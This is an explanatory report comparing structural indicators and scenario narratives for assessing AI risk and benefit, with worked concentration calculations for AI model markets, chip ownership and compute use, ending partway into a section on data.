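# Assessing AI risk and benefit: structural indicators and scenario narratives

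## What structural indicators and scenario narratives are

People who assess where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading, and whether it will do more good or harm, mostly work in one of two ways. Some measure present conditions, such as how many companies build the leading systems and who owns the chips and holds the data. Others describe possible futures and ask what each would mean. Both approaches bear on questions such as who will control the most capable AI systems in 2030 and who will gain or lose as a result.

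An analyst who works with indicators might begin by counting the computing power, or "compute", available to AI developers, because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, take enormous amounts of it to train and run. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which express a mixed fleet of chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million, but the range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it is unclear which developer had the most. The analyst must also decide whether control of compute means owning it or using it, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all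 of their chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's total. The two definitions therefore produce different lists of names and different degrees of concentration.

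A scenario writer would start in 2030 and describe several possible futures without predicting which will happen. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) presents five for British policymakers. In one, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, and the profits flow largely overseas. In another, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, which spreads both economic opportunity and the means of misuse widely. Counting chips in 2025 can't determine which of these futures will happen. The writer describes each in enough detail to show which firms, countries and workers have come out ahead.

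### What goes in and what comes out

A structural indicator is a repeatable measurement of how AI resources, markets or dependence are distributed, which an analyst uses as evidence about risk or benefit. The analyst starts with records such as chip sales, company filings, the power capacity of data centres, revenue and user numbers, and chooses which firms, market and date to cover. The analyst then picks a unit, fills the gaps with estimates and reduces the result to a share or an index, reported with a date and, in careful work, an error range. Another analyst who follows the same rules on the same records should get about the same number, though analysts can disagree about which rules to use. For instance, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 study of ties between AI companies, measures concentration by how many business relationships each company has, and notes that weighting companies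 by their share of revenue would probably give a higher figure.

A scenario narrative is a coherent account of one possible future, written either to explore consequences or to forecast. Its writers start with trends, expert opinions and a list of factors that could shape the future. They give those factors different values, discard combinations that contradict themselves, and work out a chain of events leading from the present to each remaining world. Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI governance, uses a minimal definition in which a scenario is a combination of such factors set to particular values. The result is one or more texts, often with no number attached. Two competent teams with the same evidence would write different stories without either making a mistake. The choice of which worlds to write about still has consequences. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review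 of how computer scientists use the method, quotes Cynthia Selin's remark that scenarios are "always selective and political".

An indicator describes the present or the recent past, so using it to project 2030 requires an assumption. Epoch AI gives a deliberately naive example. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and suppose their compute quadruples every year while the world's stock triples. Their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)^*t*, or about 41% after two and a half years and about 84% after five, at the end of 2030. Only the 20% comes from measurement, while the assumed growth rates amount to a very short scenario. Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt that this growth can continue until 2030, including that spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

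Scenario writers also draw on structural indicators. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, extrapolates measured trends to make its scenarios concrete. So the two methods differ less in the material they use than in how people use it.

### Plausible is not the same as probable

The review of computing research divides scenarios into predictive ones, which address what will happen, explorative ones, which address what can happen, and normative ones, which address how to reach a chosen goal. In writing about AI, the most important distinction is between exploratory scenarios, which form a set of contrasting futures, and a forecast scenario, which is a single dated storyline offered as close to a best guess. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known forecast scenario. The OECD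 paper is exploratory. In its four futures, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030, and Hobbs and colleagues decline to give any of them a probability. An exploratory set may not aim to identify the likeliest futures. For example, the Centre for Future Generations chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* for their variety and power to provoke thought as well as their plausibility.

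If a list of outcomes leaves nothing out and no two of them can happen together, their probabilities add up to 1, and someone can score those probabilities once the outcome is known. Exploratory scenarios do not form such a list. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five of its scenarios, so "the probability of scenario 4" has no meaning until someone defines what would count as scenario 4 happening. A set of four scenarios also does not imply that each has a one in four chance.

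Plausibility is a looser notion. A future is plausible if someone can describe a path to it on which no step conflicts with what people know about technology, money and human behaviour. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, an early statement of the method, asks that a story start from a reasonable version of the present and that the people in it act as decision-makers would. Detail helps with this, because a reader can check each link. But detail can only lower a probability. For any two events A and B,

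P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

A storyline can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. If it has ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.8^10, or about 11%. History also tends to produce sequences that most observers would have found implausible beforehand, according to the Hudson text, so a writer who includes only plausible events will miss some of what happens.

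"Plausible" has another use in assessments of AI risk, which can confuse readers. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call loss of human control over AI "weakly plausible", meaning that the experiments pointing towards it have serious limitations. They do not mean that loss of control is unlikely, and they give no probability for it.

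Judgements of plausibility also become outdated quickly. The OECD paper uses information up to October 2025, and in its lowest scenario AI capabilities plateau at roughly the level of that time. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science wrote that even its slowest future would have systems substantially more capable than those available then.

### Two lineages

SRI, a research institute, helped turn scenario planning into a business tool. Its short account, *Scenario planning*, gives the usual attribution of the technique to Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had thermonuclear weapons, so Kahn had no record of one to learn from. The text from the Hudson Institute, which he co-founded after leaving RAND, recommends scenarios as artificial case histories to make up for the shortage of real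 ones. Writers on advanced AI face a similar shortage of real cases.

Pierre Wack brought the approach to the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which had used forecasts to plan six years ahead. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) explains why relying on forecasts came to seem dangerous. Forecasters assume that the future will resemble the present, so their forecasts do well until a major shift, when a company needs them most. Wack cites the summer of 1981, when the median of five prominent forecasts was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

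Wack's early scenarios did not help managers make decisions. For the French market, he combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil regime, to get four possible futures. A later set for the whole company was consistent and wide-ranging, but managers found it no more useful. Wack's team then looked more closely at who held the oil and what they wanted. They calculated how many years Iran's reserves would last at the expected rate of production. The figure fell steeply in every scenario, so they concluded that Iran would stop expanding output and push for higher prices instead. That part of the future was certain, and Wack called such things "predetermined elements". The ratio of reserves to production is effectively a structural measurement, and it gave managers the help that the stories alone had not.

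According to Wack, who ran the programme and so has an interest in how it is judged, Shell's managers had thought about an event like the 1973 oil crisis in advance, though not about when it would happen. Harvard Business Review (2013), looking back on the Shell tradition, plays down prediction as its purpose. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating the method, still defines scenario planning as preparing for the future without trying to forecast it.

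Structural analysis began with the study of markets. In the mid-twentieth century, economists such as Edward Mason and Joe Bain argued that an industry's structure (the number and size of its sellers and how hard it is for new ones to enter) shapes how firms behave and therefore what customers pay. Competition authorities still use measures from that tradition, including the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' market shares.

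*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) brought a broader version of the idea that structure can cause harm into the debate on AI risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that analysts were dividing dangers into accidents, in which a system behaves as nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses a system to do harm. Both categories focus on the immediate cause of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed also considering structure, meaning the environment in which people build and use the technology and the incentives they face. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one interpretation of the First World War's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains ran exactly as designed and nobody misused them.

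One suggested test for whether a risk is structural is to imagine one person or company behaving better. If the danger would barely change, its causes are structural, and it makes more sense to ask what made the situation so dangerous than which action triggered the harm. AI could alter the structure, for instance by making hidden nuclear missiles easier to find, which would tempt even a defensive state to strike early in a crisis. Structure can also shape what people do with AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian whom its sensors had detected in time. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

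### Structural risk and structural indicators

The Uber case can be classed equally well as an accident or as a structural risk, and writers have drawn different lessons from such overlaps. Whittlestone and a co-author argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is a perspective an analyst can take on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what fraction of AI risk is structural. Google DeepMind's researchers treat structural risk as a separate category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and reserves the term for harms that arise among many agents with no single one at fault. This makes the work easier to divide, since Google DeepMind can then concentrate on misuse and misalignment, but it can lead analysts to overlook the incentives behind an accident.

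On either reading, structural risk is about harm and how it comes about, while a structural indicator is evidence, which may concern any kind of harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large international group of experts, treats the high market shares of a few general-purpose models as a warning that one faulty model could disrupt hospitals and banks at the same time. The fault would be an accident, and the market shares are evidence of how far it would spread. The danger to hidden missiles, by contrast, is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, but market shares would not reveal it. Someone always has to supply the causal argument linking the number to the harm, and that argument can be weak. According to the same review, there is no reliable way to predict how a failure would travel through connected systems.

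### Benefit, and four tasks

Both methods can be used to identify benefits as well as dangers. OpenAI's large stock of compute is evidence of concentrated power, but about half of it went to running products for around a billion people in 2025. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about risk, but they add that the structural perspective also offers a new way to think about benefits. Scenario writers have been slower to use their method for this purpose. The Hudson text holds that what can go right is harder to explore through scenarios and usually less worthwhile. Convergence Analysis finds much less published work on "theories of victory", or paths by which humanity avoids catastrophe, than on paths that lead to it. The British set is a partial exception because it includes a scenario added to balance risks with opportunities.

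Which method is better depends on the task. Vipul Naik argued in *Claim: Scenario planning is preferable to quantitative forecasting* (2014) that AI was too uncertain for numerical forecasts to be the main tool, and a commenter asked why anyone should have to choose between forecasts and scenarios. One task is describing the present, such as who has the compute, customers and data today. Another is explaining causes. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes market concentration to high barriers to entry, such as development costs that could already reach hundreds of millions of dollars per model. This explanation implies that the market would become less concentrated if those costs fell.

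The third task is predicting, which requires someone to commit to an outcome before it happens, in terms clear enough to score. The fourth is choosing a policy, and a good prediction may not help much with it. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows almost nothing about whether a given action would raise or lower that chance. The official needs at least two forecasts to judge that, one with the action and one without. They also note that defence planners prepare responses to contingencies without agreeing on how likely those contingencies are.

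## Measuring concentration in AI markets and computing power

The two standard measures of concentration both start from a list of market shares. For a concentration ratio, an analyst adds up the largest ones. If s₁ is the percentage share of the largest firm, s₂ that of the second largest and so on, the ratio for the top *n* firms is

CRₙ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ.

For the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the analyst squares every firm's share, including those of the smallest firms, and adds up the squares:

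HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms.

The concentration ratio doesn't show how the leading firms divide their combined share. Three firms that together hold 88% of a market might have about 29% each, or one might have 80% and the others 4% each. They contribute about 2,580 to the HHI in the first case and about 6,430 in the second. An analyst can still use the ratio to calculate a minimum HHI of CRₙ² / *n*, because the sum of squares is smallest when the leading firms' shares are equal.

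American competition authorities use the HHI to decide which mergers to presume illegal. Their 2010 guidelines set the threshold at an HHI above 2,500 after the merger, with a rise of more than 200. The 2023 guidelines lowered those figures to 1,800 and 100, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The presumption also applies if the merged firm would have more than 30% of the market and the HHI would rise by at least 100, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *US Antitrust Agencies Issue Final Merger Guidelines, Signal Continued Robust Enforcement*. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*, so a firm with 40% of the market that buys one with 2% adds 160 points and triggers the presumption. The law firm Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines* reports that the heads of the FTC and DOJ under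 President Trump kept the 2023 guidelines.

These tests apply only to mergers, not to firms that reach a large share by winning customers. Most of what follows therefore uses 1,800 only as a conventional threshold for a highly concentrated market.

### Spending, tokens and the choice of market

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The top-three ratio is therefore 88%. These three shares contribute 1,600, 729 and 441 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, for a total of 2,770. The remaining 12% would add almost nothing if dozens of tiny firms divided it, and 144 if one firm had all of it, so the index is between about 2,770 and 2,914. That is well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market, and about what a market with three or four equal firms would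 have.

Menlo Ventures has a stake in Anthropic, the top-ranked company, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. This sort of bias affects the HHI less than one might expect, because the index measures how unequal the shares are, not which firm holds which. If Anthropic's true share were 30%, with OpenAI at 32% and Google at 26%, the leader would change, but the three would still contribute 2,600 to the index.

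A larger difficulty is deciding whether to measure shares of spending or of something else, such as tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write and that developers usually charge for. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied token use through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a company's software send requests to a model. Most of their data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, and they checked many results against records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found that open-weight models, which they call open-source, cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence and accounted for less than 30% of tokens throughout the study period.

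These two findings are enough to show how far spending and tokens can diverge. Suppose open-weight models process 30% of tokens at a tenth of the closed models' price. Their share of spending is then

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 4%.

The HHI is also roughly 1,000 points lower than the spending figure if we assume, for illustration, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google divide the other 70% of tokens in the same proportions as in Menlo's estimate. Their shares would be 31.8%, 21.5% and 16.7%, and the squares of those shares add up to about 1,753. Ten open-weight developers with 3% each would bring the total to 1,843, just above the American threshold, while thirty with 1% each would bring it to 1,783, just below.

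This calculation simplifies the real figures by assuming that the three companies charge the same average price and that no other closed developer sells anything. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. OpenAI, which ranks second in Menlo's estimate, is not among these leaders, and xAI is not in Menlo's top three.

Neither token dataset represents the whole market. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, so they probably switch more than most companies do. Azure sold OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's during the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, which lowers Anthropic's share there regardless of demand. API data also omit people who use chatbots directly, who make up most of OpenAI's roughly one billion users.

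Competition authorities typically define a market by imagining that a single firm controls every product in it and asking whether that firm could profitably raise the price. If too many customers would switch to another product, the market has to include that product as well. By this test, "language models" may be several markets. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play mostly use much weaker ones. No single model led in every use. A firm could therefore dominate programming with a modest share of all tokens, and an HHI calculated across all uses would not show that dominance.

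Market shares also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Unless its competitors grew at the same rate, Menlo's market shares for the end of 2025 were no longer accurate by spring.

### How long the leaders stay in front

An HHI measures concentration at one moment. It doesn't measure what economists call contestability, which is how easily a new or smaller firm can displace the leaders. The index would be 2,500 in a market where the same four firms had each held 25% for twenty years, and 10,000 in one where a single firm held everything but lost it all to a newcomer every year. Yet a good new product would have a much better chance in the second market. Economists have no single formula for contestability, so they look at entry, turnover, prices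 and how hard it is for customers to switch.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from 2026, treats contestability over time as the critical issue for competition in AI. The number of developers offering language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. But a count of developers gives a very small company the same weight as OpenAI, so the OECD also counts the developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, which are those with a model that no competitor outperforms at the same price or less. Their number rose from two to eight over the past three years. They include both large technology companies and AI specialists, from the United States and China, and they typically stay on the frontier for only a few months.

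Prices have fallen at the same time. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models dropped by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, equivalent to prices roughly halving every year. Demirer and colleagues report a much steeper decline, about a thousandfold, but they track only the level of performance that was state of the art in 2023, while the OECD's index covers the whole market. They also found that the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because customers kept moving to better models. A lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill, either. The OECD points out that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

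New models quickly replace the leading ones. On OpenRouter, the most-used model usually kept its place for only a few months. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had just 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

Some of this turnover, however, comes from companies replacing their own products. Demirer and colleagues found that a new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series mostly took demand from earlier Sonnets and had little effect on other companies' models. A list of top models can change completely while the same few companies make the models. Changes in which company led, from Anthropic to Google to xAI or the reverse, are therefore better evidence of competition than changes in which model led.

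OpenRouter listed 43 model developers at the start of 2025 and 85 by early December, but most of the newcomers specialised in open-weight models, and the number of developers with closed models stayed fairly stable. The number of companies hosting open-weight models for others grew faster, from 27 to 90, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. It has therefore become easy to sell access to an existing open-weight model and fairly common to release a new one. Training a closed model that competes with the leaders remains rare, which fits the OECD's description of the market as highly oligopolistic because of high entry costs.

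Evidence is mixed on how easily customers can switch between AI models and sellers. The share of firms on Azure that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms still sent over 90% of their requests to one model, so Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting. Even when sellers offer the identical model, customers respond only moderately to price. A host that cuts its price by 10% processes a little over 10% more tokens in the short run, though this estimate is preliminary because hosts also adjust prices to demand.

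These findings support the fairly narrow claim that a small group of well-funded companies compete hard over language models, while open-weight developers put pressure on their prices. The OECD expects contestability to come under more strain in the markets for inputs. It cites estimates for 2023 in which Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and three companies had 74% of the global cloud market. Nvidia's share alone gives an HHI of at least 8,100. The HHI for the cloud market is at least 74² / 3, or about 1,825, so that market would be highly concentrated even if the three companies had equal shares. Competitors can overtake a leading model developer in a few months, but they need years to design chips or build data centres on that scale.

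### Counting the world's AI chips

Compute is an important input to AI, so analysts want to know how it is distributed, but companies rarely publish how many chips they have. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many chips were sold by dividing the revenue that Nvidia and other chip companies report by the estimated average price of each chip. It then estimates who bought them.

Nvidia has repeatedly said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among named companies. For example, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. That total includes products Microsoft would not buy for AI, such as gaming chips. Data centres bring in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft accounts for about 21% of its data-centre revenue.

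Epoch AI checks such figures against what the buyers spend on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when Meta was expanding mainly because of AI. Epoch AI considered this unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also adjusts for bulk discounts. If large buyers account for a fraction *h* of sales and pay a fraction *d* less than others, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

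(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*).

If *h* is one half and *d* is between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, a small correction compared with the uncertainty about the shares.

Epoch AI uses different methods to count the chips of other owners. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and through 2025 it rented them out but did not sell them, so Epoch AI assigns all of them to Google. For xAI, it uses the capacity of the company's data centres in Memphis. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, publishes the electrical power of its data centres, and Epoch AI converts that into chips by estimating how much power each type draws. The CoreWeave estimate is one of the few that outsiders can check. At typical rental prices, it implies revenue of about $4.9 billion for 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

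The next step is to convert the different chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures peak speed in 8-bit operations per second and uses this formula:

H100-equivalents = Σ (number of chips of type *i*) × (peak speed of type *i* / peak speed of an H100).

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion such operations per second. The peak speed of Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as high, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Useful speed also depends on a chip's memory, how quickly it moves data and the quality of its software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw calculation is usually the bottleneck. It is less reliable for comparing fleets that mainly serve users.

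Finally, Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the uncertainty in its totals. It gives each uncertain number a probability distribution, draws values from all of them thousands of times and recalculates the totals. It publishes the median, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Readers can easily misuse these ranges when comparing two companies, because the ranges can overlap even when one company certainly has more. Suppose Nvidia has sold chips equivalent to between 8 and 12 million H100s, and company A certainly bought 20% of them and company B 15%. Then A has between 1.6 and 2.4 million and B has between 1.2 and 1.8 million, but A has more than B whatever the total is. Uncertainty about the total largely cancels out when comparing shares, so the uncertainty that remains is mainly about who bought what.

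Counts based on chip sales include chips that are not yet running, because chips can sit with server makers or in unfinished data centres for weeks or months after the seller books the revenue. The world's cumulative sales came to about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but perhaps only 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's compute at just over 5%, excluding chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI has since estimated the smuggled chips at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Adding them would raise the Chinese share to between about 7% and 13%, which still excludes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

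### Owning compute and using it

According to Epoch AI, the share of the world's AI compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. An Epoch AI newsletter drawing on the same project gives lower figures, about 60% at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds later. Both sets of figures show a rise of seven or eight percentage points, so the increase is more certain than the exact share.

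A combined share of 71% for five companies is compatible with an HHI anywhere from 1,008, if their shares are equal, to more than 5,000, if one of them has nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 25% and Meta about 11.5% (2.3 million of 20 million H100-equivalents), which leaves 34.5% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If these three have equal shares, the five companies contribute 25² + 4 × 11.5², or about 1,150, to the HHI. If the three shares are as unequal as possible without any exceeding Google's, the five contribute about 1,470. CoreWeave is probably the largest owner outside the five, with around 4%, in which case the remaining 29% of compute can add no more than about 125 points.

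The HHI for ownership therefore lies between roughly 1,150 and 1,600, which is below the American merger threshold and comparable to a market with six to nine equal firms. The ratio is 71% because a handful of companies own most of the world's AI chips, while the HHI is moderate because none of those companies is close to owning most of them alone. The ratio is more useful for judging how many companies a government would have to deal with, and the HHI is more informative about whether one company could dictate terms to everyone else.

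Chip ownership is a poor guide to who is building frontier models. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and outside estimates from mid-2025 put this work at about half of the company's compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) therefore estimates use separately, drawing on companies' statements about power and spending, what is known about their data centres, and some guesswork. The table shows Epoch AI's figures for the five leading American developers, along with two sets of shares calculated from the medians. The world total used here is the 16 million H100-equivalents probably running at the end of 2025.

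| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five developers' total | Share of the world's running compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

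If the five developers are the whole market, the HHI is about 2,220. If the market is all the AI compute in the world, the same five contribute about 325. The world total is 2.6 times the five developers' total, so each developer's share is divided by 2.6 and its squared share by almost 7. The same chips can therefore look highly concentrated or widely dispersed depending on where an analyst draws the market boundary. The narrow boundary makes more sense for questions about who can train frontier models, though it leaves out Chinese developers, which the explorer did not cover at its launch.

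Ownership and use can also move in opposite directions. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by its competitor xAI. Those chips are still counted as xAI's in the ownership figures, but as Anthropic's in the figures on use. Anthropic is also starting to buy chips, and has ordered $21 billion worth of Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that planned deliveries in 2026 would amount to about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the standard conversion. That is more compute than Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025.

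Even the "use" of compute can be interpreted in different ways. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on machines OpenAI does not control, and shares the revenue with OpenAI. Counting that compute as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by about 25% and make its lead over Google DeepMind look much clearer than it does in the table.

### How well compute stands in for capability

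Analysts count chips mostly to estimate other things, such as which developer has the most capable models or will have them soon. Compute is a reasonable proxy for capability if all developers turn one into the other at about the same rate, but recent disclosures suggest that they do not.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, or finding methods that get more capability from the same amount of calculation, has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, concluded that compute tracks the frontier less well than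 people expected, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). He added that capabilities could improve faster without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the algorithm research.

A developer's stock of chips is only loosely related to the size of its training runs. By a rough calculation, if all the compute that Anthropic used at the end of 2025 went to one training run at 30% of its peak speed, the run would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 39 hours. No developer can use its whole fleet this way, since the chips are scattered and in use for other work, but the calculation shows that training a released model takes only a small part of a year's compute. Developers use the rest to serve customers, produce training data and run experiments. At OpenAI, most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than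 final training runs.

The Anthropic figures cover most of the 2026 models, but not all of them. In a discussion under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The figures also come from one company, which believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If it is right, a given share of compute produces more capability at Anthropic than elsewhere, which is another reason not to infer capability directly from the table.

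OpenAI's models provide a second line of evidence. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this, so lower is better. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on Kaplan's article, lists the models' losses and their scores on a general capability index. GPT-4o and the later o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, while o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. In explaining why GPT-4.5 departs from the trend, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it was the larger model. OpenAI thus got a less capable system by using more compute for pretraining than by improving the training that followed. These comparisons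 don't cleanly separate the effects of algorithms and compute, because reinforcement learning also uses compute.

Algorithmic progress and compute are hard to separate in general. Many algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If two developers adopt such a design, the one with more compute gains more from it. Developers also need compute to discover and test new methods. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A developer's share of compute is therefore better evidence of how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve than of how good its current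 model is.

Even where compute does drive capability, shares exaggerate the gap. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so an advantage in chips translates into a lead that grows only with its logarithm. Define effective compute as the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If everyone's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and one developer has *r* times as much as another, its lead in years is

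log *r* / log *g*.

If *g* is 10, a value chosen purely for illustration, a fivefold advantage is worth 0.7 years, or a little over eight months. Google alone has about that advantage over all Chinese companies combined in official chip ownership. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind the American frontier. The similarity between these figures does not validate the formula, because the growth rate is an assumption and Chinese companies do not pool their chips. ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not learn from American models and methods. Some of what keeps them close is therefore unrelated to compute, and chip counts do not measure it.

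Better data could fix part of this. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their research AI systems carry out. Epoch AI's current estimates treat a company that uses a million chips to answer customers' questions as equal to one that uses a million chips to search for better algorithms, and these figures would let an analyst distinguish them.

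## Measuring concentration of data and information

Ownership shares are a poor measure of how concentrated data is, because several developers can hold the same data at once, whereas a chip can be in only one data centre at a time. If five developers each download the same copy of the public web, each of them has all of it. An analyst who credited each developer with a fifth of the total would get a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,000, which counts as highly concentrated, although none of the five is keeping anything from the others. A better measure would count only the data that one developer has and its competitors can't get, though outsiders rarely know how much of that data there is.

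Prices are also a poor guide to concentration. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) start from the old economic problem that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero however useful it is. A free dataset may be worthless, or every developer may depend on it. They expect most of the gains to go to whoever can collect and process information on a large scale, not to the people who produce it. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure this. If they are right, part of the advantage that people attribute to data comes from compute and capital.

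The volume of data can also mislead, because the value of data depends on its quality and on how a developer uses it. A small set of expert-written problems may improve a model's mathematics more than a huge number of web pages. This matters more as developers run short of new public text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the supply of public web data is approaching saturation, and that developers also use licensed archives, their users' conversations, text generated by other models, and work they commission from people.

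### Sources, licences, crawlers and users

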